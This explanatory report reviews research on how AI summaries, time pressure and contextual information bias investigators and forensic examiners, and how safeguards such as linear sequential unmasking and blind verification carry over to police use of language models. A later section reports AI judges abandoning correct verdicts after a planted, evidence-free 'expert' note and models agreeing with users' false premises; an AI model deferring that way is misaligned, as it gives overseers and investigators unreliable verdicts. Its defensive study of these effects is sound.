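Most police tools produce summaries rather than conclusions such as ratings or diagnoses. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment on the effect of reading an AI summary before or after its sources. In the experiment, 278 American adults saw four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Each product came with an AI summary of customer reviews and four of those reviews, and the summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale after reading the summary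 and after reading the reviews.

A summary shown before the reviews moved people's attitude to the product by about 0.9 points in its direction, compared with about 0.4 points when it was shown after them. Negative summaries had much more effect than positive ones. When shown first, a negative summary shifted attitudes by roughly 1.5 points and a positive one by 0.3. This difference is relevant when a summary is about a suspect.

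The reviews influenced people about equally whether they read them before or after the summary. When the reviews contradicted a summary that people had already read, most participants changed their rating. This is some of the most encouraging evidence on anchoring, since it suggests that an officer who reads the sources after a misleading summary can still correct their view. But the experiment showed every participant four short reviews, whereas a detective has to choose to open a 90-minute interview and may not do so because they already have a summary. Wang and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research in which people who saw an AI summary in their search results were less likely to click on the links.

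Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. In about 28 per cent of cases, the summary had influenced them more than the reviews had, but they ranked the reviews as more helpful. They made the opposite mistake in about 5 per cent of cases. An officer who tells a court that the AI summary did not influence them may be sincere, but the court should give that assurance little weight.

Shopping decisions are very different from criminal investigations, and the researchers had rewritten the summaries to be uniformly positive or negative, which real ones seldom are. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used a task more like reading a case file. Their 393 participants played town councillors deciding whether to accept a polluting company's offer to clean up the water supply if the town dropped its lawsuits. They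 had seven documents of mixed relevance and reliability, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. Some participants could ask a chatbot about the documents for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout, and some not at all. Half had 10 minutes and half had 30.

When given 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot tended to write better-argued essays than people who had it from the start. People with early or constant access remembered less of the documents than people with no chatbot. Those who got the chatbot late wrote less one-sided essays than people who never used it. All the groups rated their own thinking about the same.

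In the researchers' tests, the chatbot never misrepresented a document. The loss of recall therefore probably came from using it too early, which a better model would not fix. An investigator who has taken in less of the file is less likely to notice, weeks later, that a new statement contradicts an old one.

Seeing the AI's account early may also make people less willing to stay undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy only partly restored that willingness. In the first days of an investigation, "we don't know yet" is often the correct answer, and it keeps officers looking.

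### Working against the clock

The results reversed when Zhi and colleagues allowed only 10 minutes. People who had the chatbot from the start then wrote better essays, scoring 3.8 points with early access and 3.5 with constant access, against 2.75 with no chatbot. The score counts sound arguments and references to sources and subtracts fabrications and mistakes, so it measures how well people covered the file, not whether they made the right decision. Even so, someone with too little time to read everything seems to do better with a reliable guide at the start.

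The same time pressure also increases people's reliance on the AI's answer. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts estimated tumour cells alone and then again with an AI system. Without a time limit, an AI estimate that was 10 points higher was associated with a final answer about 4.1 points higher. With a 10-second countdown, the final answer was 4.8 points higher, and the experts gave less weight to their own earlier estimates. A separate measure of reliance on the AI, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting its estimate completely, rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

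Giving an adviser about half the weight is sensible if the adviser is independent and roughly as good as you are. Here, though, about half of the AI estimates were highly accurate and many of the others were far off. The experts gave poor estimates less weight than good ones but could not disregard them. The AI led them to abandon a right answer in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent) and to correct a wrong one in 29, although it still helped on average.

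Overworked investigators are therefore likely to gain the most from reading an AI summary first, but also to be the least able to disregard it when it is wrong. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the summary is wrong, so a force that hasn't measured this cannot know whether reading the summary first helps its busiest staff.

### When the case lasts for months

These experiments each took no more than hours, except that the pathologists' sessions were two weeks apart. No published field study appears to have compared the two orders among detectives or charging lawyers working on live cases, where there are reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller effect.

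The main reason to expect larger effects in real investigations is that the experiments supplied all the evidence, so participants could misread a testimony but could not fail to collect it. If the first summary of the bottle case leaves out the second man, the detective may never ask the neighbours for their doorbell footage, and the cameras may have recorded over it by the time anyone thinks of him. Rereading the file would not help, because the footage was never in it.

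A summary is also harder to challenge than a rating of guilt. Agudo and colleagues' participants could see that the AI contradicted the witnesses. A summary can give four sentences to the former partner's temper and half a sentence to the neighbour's doubt without contradicting any of the evidence, so the reader has no conflict to notice.

Long cases offer opportunities for correction that a short experiment does not. New evidence arrives, a supervisor asks questions, and a defence lawyer has reason to look for another explanation. Wang and colleagues found that reviews could displace a summary, which gives some hope that original evidence can do the same if somebody reads it.

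The length of a case also makes "first" hard to define. A detective might watch the woman's interview on Monday and record a view, read an AI summary of the whole file on Tuesday, and open the suspect's phone records on Wednesday. They would have judged the interview before reading the AI's account of it, but read the AI's account of the phone records before seeing the records themselves. To put their own judgement first throughout, they would have to record a view of each important item before reading any AI account of it.

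Specialists disagree about the order in which to review evidence even when people produced all of it. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child abuse file containing a video of the child's police interview, a transcript of it and a statement from the suspect. Nineteen would read the transcript, watch the video and then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the video first, then read the transcript and the statement, because they wanted to start with the original and most accurate record. Some of the others worried that the child's visible emotion would sway them.

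Judging the X-ray before seeing the AI's output added no time for the radiologists, because they had to look at the X-ray either way. Detectives can work the same way with the main witness interviews, which somebody must watch in full anyway. But nobody can form an independent view of 800 hours of CCTV before asking a model what is in it, so for that kind of material the AI's account has to come first.

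## What is linear sequential unmasking, and does it work?

Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) is a forensic procedure in which an examiner analyses the crime-scene evidence and records the result before seeing the suspect's sample. It is a strict form of judgement-first working because it also limits how far the examiner may change the record afterwards. Psychologists and forensic scientists designed it for fingerprints, bullets, handwriting and other evidence that people compare by eye, after finding that experts could reach different conclusions about the same evidence depending on what else they knew about the case.

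### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004 terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid. The FBI ran a fingerprint from the investigation through a database and found a similar one belonging to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon. Senior FBI examiners declared with "100%" certainty that the fingerprint was his, and the FBI arrested him. The Spanish police later matched it to another man.

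Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, identify four ways the FBI's methods made the mistake more likely. The database had marked Mayfield's prints as similar to the crime-scene mark before any examiner compared them. The examiners then studied the two side by side without first assessing each on its own. They also knew that he was on an FBI watch list. According to a 2025 summary of the same title by CSAFE, an American forensic research centre, he was on the list because he had represented someone accused of terrorism. Finally, the colleagues who verified the match knew that the first examiner had already declared one.

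The US Justice Department's inspector general concluded that confirmation bias had played a part. The side-by-side comparison had probably encouraged circular reasoning, in which examiners see features in the mark because they have just seen them in the suspect's print. The verifiers already knew their colleague's answer, so their agreement was less independent than it looked.

### Experts who contradicted themselves

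Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) tested whether misleading context could make experts abandon a correct match. A colleague gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, and said, falsely, that it was the FBI's mistaken Mayfield match. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point within a year but did not know that this was the test. Four of the five changed their answers, three to a definite non-match and one to "insufficient information". According to the National Institute of Justice's *Does contextual information affect expert opinions*, this was the first such study in the real conditions of the criminal justice system.

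The story was extreme, and every examiner who looked at an old pair heard it, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds without it. A follow-up by Dror and Charlton used the kind of remark examiners hear in ordinary cases. Stewart and Kukucka report that examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements after hearing, for example, that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi.

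That often-quoted figure is 4 out of 24 judgements by six examiners. The same examiners changed their minds on 2 of the 24 pairs (8 per cent) that they re-examined with no added information, and chance could easily explain the difference. All four changes were away from a match, after information suggesting that the suspect was innocent. Information suggesting guilt did not change any of the 12 earlier exclusions, so this experiment did not reproduce the kind of error that led to Mayfield's arrest.

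The experiment still helps show how much examiners vary without misleading context. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a larger study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10 per cent of the time. A procedure that only removed bias would leave this inconsistency in place.

DNA analysts have to interpret samples that mix several people's DNA, even though DNA analysis seems to leave less room for opinion. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which analysts formed different opinions of the same mixture when they knew that one of the suspects had accepted a plea bargain. The plea bargain may be good evidence that the suspects committed the crime, but it has no bearing on whose DNA is in the sample.

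Stewart and Kukucka's experiment on face searches had a second task, which tested contextual bias. Participants again compared a robber's image with photographs of three other men, but a short note about each man replaced the confidence score. One note said the man had been convicted of similar crimes and recently paroled, another said he had been in prison when the robbery took place, and the third said he had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers assigned the notes to the faces at random.

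Of the 84 people who picked one of the three men, 51.2 per cent chose the one with the similar convictions, 26.2 per cent the one who had been in prison and 22.6 per cent the one from the Coast Guard. If the notes had made no difference, about a third would have chosen each man. The man in prison could not have committed the robbery, yet 22 people chose him. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some of them noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

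These participants were members of the public, but the wider research also covers professionals. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) quotes a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which found 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that demonstrate confirmation bias. The effect is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, such as difficult fingerprints, incomplete bite marks and inconclusive polygraph charts.

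Irrelevant information often reaches examiners. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) cites research in which more than 40 per cent of fingerprint examination requests included the suspect's criminal history. Telling people to ignore such information doesn't work well. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) cites a meta-analysis covering 8,474 people, in which inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even when they had been told to ignore it. Forensic psychologists have therefore concentrated on controlling what examiners see and when they see it.

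### One fingerprint, step by step

Dror, Thompson and Meissner proposed LSU for this purpose in *Context Management Toolbox*, a 2015 letter to the *Journal of Forensic Sciences*. Suppose police recover a smudged fingerprint from the bottle that hit the woman's brother and want to know whether her former partner left it.

The examiner first receives only the mark and the technical details needed to interpret it, such as the surface it came from and the method used to lift it. She does not receive the former partner's prints or any account of the case. She decides whether the mark is clear enough to compare before she sees any prints, because seeing one could affect her judgment. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, found that examiners were more inclined to call a mark suitable for comparison when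 they saw it beside a print that did not match it.

She then records the features she can see, such as places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and how confident she is in each. Suppose she records twelve, nine with confidence and three with doubt. She sees the former partner's prints and makes the comparison only after this record is complete.

At that point she may want to revise her analysis. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* quotes a definition of LSU that includes a "balanced restriction" on such changes. For example, a laboratory could let her reconsider the three doubtful features but not the nine she was sure of. She would have to record each change, so that a colleague or a court could compare her analysis before and after she saw the suspect's prints.

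Some revision is reasonable, because a clear print can help an examiner recognise that a doubtful line in a smudge is a ridge. The limit prevents her from explaining away a feature that doesn't fit. If one of the nine features she was confident about is missing from the former partner's finger, she can't decide afterwards that it was only dirt, and has to account for the difference in her conclusion.

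LSU still leaves room for bias because the examiner has the suspect's print in front of her when she judges whether the features in the two prints agree. Stewart and Kukucka similarly argue that in face searches, recording a decision before revealing the software's scores would not necessarily prevent bias but would make its possible influence visible. The FBI laboratory moved towards this linear approach after the Mayfield case, at least partly in response to the inspector general's criticism of circular reasoning.

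### Scoring what an examiner should see

LSU needs a crime-scene sample and something to compare it with. A pathologist who examines a body, or an analyst who searches a laptop, may have no equivalent of the suspect's print. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka published LSU-Expanded (LSU-E), which applies the idea to any forensic decision and also aims to make experts more consistent. It puts information in order using three criteria:

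- Biasing power is how strongly the information could push someone towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how far different people would take the information to mean the same thing.
- Relevance is how essential the information is to the task.

People should start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Otgaar and colleagues give the example of a pathologist, who should examine the body before reading other information about the death.

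Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned the criteria into a worksheet. The user records each item of information and its source, scores it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and notes how to reduce any harm it might do. A low score is always better, so the worksheet uses subjectivity and irrelevance as criteria instead of objectivity and relevance. The table below applies their suggested scores to the fingerprint on the bottle, assuming the laboratory also ran the mark through its database.

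| Item of information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the examiner sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mark on the bottle | 1 | 3 | 1 | First, and alone |
| The former partner's fingerprints | 4 | 4 | 1 | After recording the features of the mark |
| The ranking from the database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | After comparing the prints and recording a decision |
| Another examiner's conclusion about the mark | 4 | 3 | 5 | Not before reporting |
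| The former partner's conviction for violence | 4 | 4 | 5 | Not at all |

The former partner's prints and his conviction have the same biasing power and subjectivity. They differ only in relevance, because the examiner needs the prints for the comparison but not the conviction. If a laboratory withheld everything with a biasing power of 4, she would have nothing to compare the mark to.

The scores depend on the case and the discipline. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest 1 or 2 for the subjectivity of a pristine mark and 5 for a very poor one. They rate the type of crime as largely irrelevant, but note that a bloodstain analyst may need to know it even when a fingerprint examiner does not. They based the scores on published experiments, but the scores are still judgements, and another team might reasonably choose different numbers. They suggest that laboratories could withhold from the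 examiner any information that scores above a cut-off, but do not specify the cut-off.

Delaying when the examiner sees an item is not always enough. In the worked example of the Mayfield case, a second analyst runs the database search and shuffles the candidates before passing them on. The examiner compares the prints in that random order, then sees the original ranking, and must document and justify any change of mind. This would counter fingerprint examiners' tendency to favour the print at the top of the list.

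### Case managers, blind checks and line-ups

An examiner can't decide which information to avoid without reading it, so someone else has to. In many proposals this is a case manager, who reads the whole file and releases the relevant information to the examiner in order. The case manager also screens emails and phone calls, because a detective who asks "have you matched our man yet?" reveals the answer he expects.

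Sometimes the biasing information is part of the evidence. A pathologist can't examine a body without seeing the person's race, which they may have learned to associate with homicide from past cases. Dror suggests that a pathologist could judge from the X-rays, without knowing the person's race, whether the injuries fit a fall.

In blind verification, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first result, which addresses the weakness of the second opinion in the Mayfield case. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite several studies, including a field study of bullet and cartridge comparisons, in which verifiers who knew the first conclusion tended to agree with it. In April 2024 an Oregon judge barred prosecutors from telling the court that a second firearms examiner had verified a result, citing "reasons to question the value of the verifier's conclusion". For the check to be blind,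 a laboratory also has to send some non-matches for verification, because if it sends only matches, the second examiner can guess what the first one decided.

An evidence line-up works like a police identity parade. Instead of one suspect's prints, the examiner receives several sets, and all but the suspect's come from people known to be innocent. An examiner guessing among five sets would pick an innocent person's about four times in five, and the laboratory would know the match was wrong. In a comparison with a single suspect, the same guess would look like a match. For the same reason, Stewart and Kukucka recommend adding known-innocent faces to face searches, such as photographs of similar-looking people who died before the crime.

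Experiments with novices, trainees and fingerprint experts provide some support for line-ups. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate their biasing power at 2, compared with 4 for the standard comparison, because line-ups make examiners more cautious about declaring a match. That caution may also lead examiners to miss some true matches.

Examiners and investigators can also test the evidence against several explanations at once. If the mark on the bottle matches the former partner, he may have hit the brother with it. Or he may have picked it up earlier that evening or on a previous visit, and a second man may have used it. A match supports all of these explanations, so it can't show who struck the blow. Dror recommends that crime scene investigators form their own hypothesis from the scene before they hear the police theory, and then compare the two.

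### How one bias spreads

All these procedures protect a single decision, but most criminal cases depend on many people's decisions. Dror uses the Swiss cheese model, a standard idea in accident prevention, to explain why involving many people should protect innocent suspects. Each check has holes, like a slice of Swiss cheese, but the next check should catch an error that gets through. If four checks each independently miss one error in ten, only one error in 10,000 gets past all of them. But if the last three people simply follow the first, one error in ten gets through.

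Dror describes two ways in which the checks stop being independent. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several people, as when an officer might tell the fingerprint examiner, the DNA analyst and the doctor treating the brother that the former partner has a conviction for violence. In a bias snowball, each person who has been influenced influences the next. For example, the fingerprint examiner declares a weak match partly because of the conviction, the DNA analyst hears about both the conviction and the match, and the charging lawyer reads three findings that seem to support one another.

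Dror's remedy is compartmentalisation, which means that people working on one part of a case see findings from the others only if they need them. A person who collected fingerprints at a scene would not compare them in the laboratory, and prosecutors would not ask a laboratory to reconsider or reword an unhelpful report. He also wants all communication between police, laboratories and prosecutors recorded, partly because people would be less willing to pass on irrelevant details if others could see that they had.

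The argument is convincing, and the examples are real. In one study, forensic anthropologists determining a skeleton's sex were influenced by details such as whether it had been found in men's or women's clothing. But Dror's paper presents no new data and does not show how much bias typically grows as it passes from one person to another.

### Does putting information in order reduce bias?

The evidence that context can bias forensic judgements is strong because it comes from many disciplines and kinds of decision. It is a weaker guide to how often this happens, because Quigley-McBride and colleagues' catalogue includes only studies that found an effect, many of them with novices or small groups of experts. Far fewer researchers have tested whether LSU and LSU-E make examiners more accurate.

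Oberlader and Verschuere ran one of the few direct tests of whether the order of information matters. They gave 308 people an invented case of a man imprisoned for raping a colleague. Participants, most of whom had no experience of such assessments, estimated his risk of reoffending with a short scoring tool based on facts such as his age and criminal record. The correct score put his risk below average. Participants then said whether their own assessment would be lower than, equal to or higher than the score.

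The researchers also wrote details that the tool did not need, such as the man's denial and his lack of empathy for the victim. One group never saw them, a second saw them before using the tool, and a third saw them only after using it and learning the correct score. If delaying these details works, the third group should have stayed closer to the correct score than the second.

| When participants saw the irrelevant details | Share whose assessment differed from the score |
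|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the tool | 76% |
| After using the tool | 72% |

The irrelevant details raised people's estimates of the risk in nearly every case where the estimates differed, and delaying the details made almost no difference. The data were about 7.5 times more likely if delaying the details had no effect than if it reduced the bias. Excluding the quarter of participants who had used the tool incorrectly lowered that ratio to 2.75, so the result is fairly good evidence against a large benefit but doesn't rule out a small one.

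A second preregistered experiment, *Blind to the Truth*, found something similar with 467 people who assessed a victim's statement. They scored the statement on four criteria and then judged how credible it was overall. Information about the context did not change the scores, but it strongly biased the overall judgement, and showing it after the scoring did not reduce that bias.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who helped to develop LSU-E and its worksheet, objected that the first experiment gave too pessimistic a picture. They argued that LSU-E should keep irrelevant information from the assessor entirely, whereas the experiment only delayed it. They also noted that real assessors do not learn the correct score before making up their minds. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that assessors in forensic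 psychology get little guidance on which information to use, so it is reasonable to assume that they often use irrelevant details. Oberlader and Verschuere had given every participant the correct score so that all of them started from the same point.

The results fit both sides' arguments. The group that followed LSU-E most closely never saw the irrelevant details, and it was much less biased. The experiment therefore supports removing irrelevant information. It also shows that changing the order of information is a poor substitute when people see everything before they make their final decision. Agudo and colleagues' volunteers similarly lost much of the advantage of judging first once they saw the AI's wrong rating.

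Neither experiment tested LSU as its designers intended. Participants could depart from their first result without limit, whereas LSU limits changes and requires the examiner to record them. They also weren't comparing a crime-scene mark with a suspect's, the task LSU was built for.

The first experiment does offer some support for keeping a record. Participants had to justify their assessments in writing, and in the two groups that saw the irrelevant details, 109 of the 140 people who gave reasons for a higher risk than the score cited those details. Anyone reading their reasons could have seen what had influenced them and challenged it. Real examiners may be less open, or may not know what influenced them, but a reviewer could still question their written reasons.

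### Trials in working laboratories

A growing number of laboratories use LSU, but few have published accounts of how they do it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite three, on firearms, bloodstains and insects found with bodies, as examples of how to put the procedures into practice, not as evidence that they reduce mistakes. Their own paper offers a worksheet and worked examples, but does not compare laboratories that use the worksheet with laboratories that don't.

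Accuracy is hard to measure in casework because nobody knows for certain who left most crime-scene marks. A conviction does not prove that the examiner was right, especially if the match helped to secure it. Laboratories can get around this by slipping test samples with known answers into normal casework. A convincing trial would give the same difficult samples to some examiners using the usual procedure and to others using LSU, then count each group's false matches, missed matches and inconclusive results. It would need many samples, because experts sometimes change their minds even when nothing else has changed.

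More of these tests should come from people who did not design the procedures. Dror co-wrote the early fingerprint experiments, the DNA study, the LSU proposal, LSU-E and the worksheet. His involvement is no reason to dismiss the work, but it makes independent results, including disappointing ones, especially valuable, as with Oberlader and Verschuere's.

In the meantime, the case for LSU relies on reasoning from the experiments on bias, which is stronger for some parts of LSU than for others. Removing irrelevant details needs little further proof, because information that examiners never see can't influence them. Blind verification is similarly well supported, because a second examiner who doesn't know the first result can't copy it. The benefit of changing the order of relevant information is less certain, and depends on whether the limits on revision hold in practice.

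### Objections and replies

Some examiners object that context makes them more accurate, and Curley and colleagues found a case where it did. They showed 195 people short CCTV-style clips, each followed by a photograph of a face, and asked whether the two showed the same person. Before some of the photographs, participants read that someone with exceptional face recognition skills had judged them a match. When the two did show the same person, reading this made participants faster, more confident and more accurate.

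Stewart and Kukucka reply that an examiner who reaches the right answer because of irrelevant information has contributed nothing. A court wants the examiner's view of the faces or the ridges, and will count it as separate from the rest of the evidence. Suppose the odds before the eyewitness and fingerprint evidence are ten to one against the suspect being guilty. An eyewitness identification that is ten times as likely if he is guilty makes the odds even, a 50 per cent chance of guilt. Suppose also that the mark is unreadable, and the examiner declares a match only because of the eyewitness. The true chance of guilt is still 50 per cent. But jurors who believe that a fingerprint match is a hundred times as likely if he is guilty would put it at 99 per cent, because they have counted the eyewitness twice.

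This reply is convincing for specialists whose findings someone else will combine with the rest of the evidence. It is less convincing for detectives and prosecutors, who have to combine the evidence themselves and so eventually need most of the context. Dror advises them to start with the more objective material, for example by watching camera footage before reading eyewitness statements. The experiments by Oberlader and Verschuere give reason to doubt that this order alone would be enough.

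Cost is another objection. Case managers and blind verifiers take staff time, and a small unit may have only one examiner qualified to compare a particular kind of evidence. However, analysing the mark before looking at the suspect's print adds very little work, since the examiner has to do both anyway. Quigley-McBride and colleagues also recommend keeping one shared worksheet for each case, so that staff do not score the same information repeatedly. Because bias has the most effect on ambiguous evidence, a laboratory with little money could reserve line-ups and blind verification for marks the examiner rated as difficult before seeing the suspect's prints.

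Laboratories may also fear that recording when examiners change their minds will help the defence, and Dror considers this fear justified in an adversarial system. But experiments with mock jurors suggest that openness can also help an expert. Jurors gave less weight to testimony when they learned that bias might have affected it, but more when they heard that the examiner had followed procedures to prevent bias.

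The hardest dispute is about what counts as relevant. For a fingerprint, most people would agree that the ridges matter and the suspect's criminal record does not. Oberlader and Verschuere argue that forensic psychology has no such consensus. German law requires experts who assess the risk of reoffending to consider the individual case as well as any standard score, and experts often give weight to factors that research has not linked to reoffending. Their experiment treated the offender's lack of empathy as irrelevant because the scoring tool did not need it, but some assessors would consider it important. Under LSU-E, a case manager would have to decide this before the assessor saw the file. Laboratories can make that decision less arbitrary by writing general rules on relevance before anyone has a particular suspect in mind.

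## Which forensic safeguards carry over to AI?

Forensic safeguards are designed for an examiner who has a narrow task, a small amount of evidence and a colleague who can hold back the rest of the file. A detective rarely has any of these. She has to combine all the evidence herself, and she may be using a language model because there is too much to read. The model can work in conditions close to the examiner's, because software can give it one interview or message thread at a time, withhold the suspect's criminal record and the police theory, and start afresh for each one. Some safeguards therefore work better on the model than on the person who reads its output.

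Nobody appears to have tested these safeguards on police officers using language models. The case for each depends on experiments in other fields, and on whether the conditions that make it work in a laboratory also hold when officers use these models.

| Forensic safeguard | Does it carry over? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Examining evidence before any interpretation | Whole for key interviews, in part for bulk material | For bulk material, the officer reads a slice first and samples the rest afterwards |
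| Removing irrelevant information | Hardly for the detective, largely for the model | The model works without the police theory, and a separate run adds it |
| Recording a judgement first | With changes | Where nobody can read everything, the officer records hypotheses |
| Limiting later changes | With changes | The officer may change any view but has to cite original evidence |
| Blind verification | Whole, if a person works from the source | A second run of a model does not count |
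| Separating tasks | Whole | AI summaries stay out of laboratory requests and other models' prompts |
| Evidence line-ups | In part | Officers see a shuffled shortlist of leads without scores |
| Competing hypotheses | With changes | Alternatives come before any recommendation |

### Looking at the evidence first

The laboratory order applies in full to the main interviews in a case. In the case of the woman and the bottle, the detective can watch the woman's interview and note its main points before opening the AI summary, which fits Dror's advice to start with the evidence.

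Transcripts need the same care. Dror advises that jurors should hear a recording before they see its transcript, because the text shapes what they hear. The same applies to an officer who checks an AI transcript by listening with the text in front of her. If the transcript attributes "I'll kill you" to the former partner, she will probably hear his voice in the shouting. For the few passages that could decide the charge, she can listen and write down the words and the speaker before she opens the transcript. Doing this for a whole interview would take too long.

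For bulk material such as 800 hours of CCTV, the principle holds only in part. Police can keep some of it by using the model to find things rather than describe them. Ogbonna and colleagues quote a participant in their workshop for the PROBabLE Futures research project who wanted police to use AI as an "information sieve". A sieve returns original messages or clips for the officer to look at, whereas a summary replaces them with the model's account. Before running the search, the officer can also review all the material from a chosen date or place, so that some of what she knows did not come from the model.

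### Blinding the detective and blinding the model

A detective needs the background information that laboratories hide from examiners. She has to know about the former partner's conviction for violence to judge the danger to the woman, and she can't forget it when she assesses the bottle.

Blinding people can still work for single decisions. Dror cites data showing that a suspect's race can bias prosecutors' charging decisions, and that prosecutors are less biased when they do not know it. Language models could help with blinding, since Calder and colleagues expect police to use them for redaction, among other tasks. A model could remove the conviction from the request sent to the fingerprint laboratory, which a small unit may have no case manager to do. Someone would have to check the result, because one missed line would reveal the conviction to the examiner.

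Blinding the model is easier, and there is evidence that it matters. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, asked four models to judge whether another AI system had completed tasks such as moving records between databases. The models could open the files and run tests. In some runs the researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the one the model gave without the note. The note contained no evidence, yet it overturned up to 40 per cent of the model's correct verdicts for some combinations of model and task.

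In 67 to 75 per cent of these reversals by the two Anthropic models in the study, the model examined the evidence, wrote down the right conclusion and then gave the verdict in the note. A prompt that begins "The inspector is satisfied that he planned this" has much the same form as the note. Checking software is very different from reading a police file, but that difference may make models easier to sway. They were harder to sway on tasks with clear tests to run, and a file of witness statements has none.

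Brown and colleagues found that telling one of the models to reach its own conclusion cut the share of right verdicts that the note overturned from 18 to 5 per cent. But when the model's first verdict was wrong, and the note therefore happened to be right, the instruction also cut the share of verdicts that the note corrected from 30 to 12 per cent. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should teach models to weigh such notes and not simply hide the notes from them. This is reasonable, since about a third of the corrections came from better investigation.

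Police can run the model twice, first with only the evidence and a plain question, then in a new conversation with the background added, such as a neighbour's statement about a second man. The officer compares the two outputs, and any difference shows what the background changed. This applies linear sequential unmasking to software, which suits the method better than people do. An examiner can't forget having seen a suspect's print, but a new conversation carries over nothing from the old one, provided that staff turn off any memory feature.

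Forces could also replace names with labels such as "Person A", to remove cues to sex and ethnicity. This is hard when a phone contains many nicknames, and a model that mixes up two people could do more damage than the bias the labels are meant to reduce.

### Neutral prompts, fixed in advance

A loaded question can steer a model even when the model receives no background information. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) contrasts "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" with "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" The police equivalents would be "Which messages mention the evening of the attack?" and "Which messages show that he planned the attack?"

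The form of the sentence also matters. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models agreed with users much more readily when they made statements than when they asked questions, and more still when the statements were in the first person. In the experiments with the false note, asserting that there was an error influenced the model far more than asking it to check for one. "I think he planned it, can you confirm?" is therefore about the worst way to ask. Dror gives the same advice about questioning people. Someone who knows the suspect and is about to watch footage of a crime should be asked "Do you recognise anyone?" rather than "Is this him?"

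Calder and colleagues note that developers can write prompts into the tool so that officers choose from a menu. This makes results more consistent and removes the temptation to argue with the software. But a biased prompt would bias every case in which the force used it, so prosecutors and defence lawyers should read the prompts before anyone uses them.

Workshop participants instead saw value in letting experienced officers choose their own questions, because they thought those officers would know what to ask. Ogbonna and colleagues recommend giving them priority access. A tool could support both approaches by running the fixed prompt first. Officers could then ask whatever they like, as long as the tool saves their questions and keeps the first answer unchanged.

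### A first view and the reasons for changing it

Investigators can easily adopt the forensic laboratory practice of recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output. But the record does not stop people from abandoning a correct judgement afterwards, as the Spanish volunteers did when they saw a wrong AI rating.

Agreement among several models makes this worse. In the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba, participants recorded an answer before seeing any advice. When three AI advisers all gave the same wrong answer, people who had been right kept their answer only 21 per cent of the time when predicting incomes and 42 per cent when predicting reoffending. When only two of the three were wrong, the figures were 60 and 75 per cent. These averages are rough because each task had about 30 participants, some of whom met few such cases.

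Linear sequential unmasking deals with this by restricting which parts of the record an examiner may revise. A detective can't work under that rule, because she should change her mind when new evidence arrives. The advice was also often worth taking. In the income task, when all three advisers gave the right answer, people who had been wrong switched to it 90 per cent of the time, and a ban on changes would have prevented those corrections.

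A better rule for detectives would limit the reasons for changing a note. Suppose a detective has written that nobody else seems to have been involved, and an AI summary mentions a man by the gate. She could revise her note only after listening to the neighbour's interview and citing the place where he mentions the man. Detectives could still use good advice after a few minutes' checking, and a supervisor could check the cited passage. Nobody has tested this rule in an experiment, and an officer in a hurry could cite a passage without listening to it.

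With bulk material, the detective has no first judgement to record, but she can still write down the possible explanations of the case and what she would expect to find if each were true.

### A second reader who goes back to the source

Blind verification works because the second examiner looks at the same mark as the first. A supervisor who reads only an AI summary and finds it convincing has not verified it, because she has seen only the first result. To verify the summary, a second officer has to work from the woman's interview and the list of points to prove, write down the facts that matter, and give them to someone who compares them with the summary. The second officer should not see the summary first, or she will tend to look for the facts it contains and overlook facts it left out.

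That could take more than an hour for each long interview, so forces would have to choose which cases to check. The obvious candidates are cases in which the charge depends on one witness, plus a random share of the rest. The random share should include summaries in which the first officer found nothing wrong, for the same reason that laboratories need to send some non-matches for verification.

Using another model as a check is risky because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models on standard tests. When two related models from Meta were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that the figure was about 60 per cent across pairs of models on the same leaderboard. With four-option questions and random errors, it would be 33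 per cent. More accurate models had more errors in common, so this problem may grow as models improve.

Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

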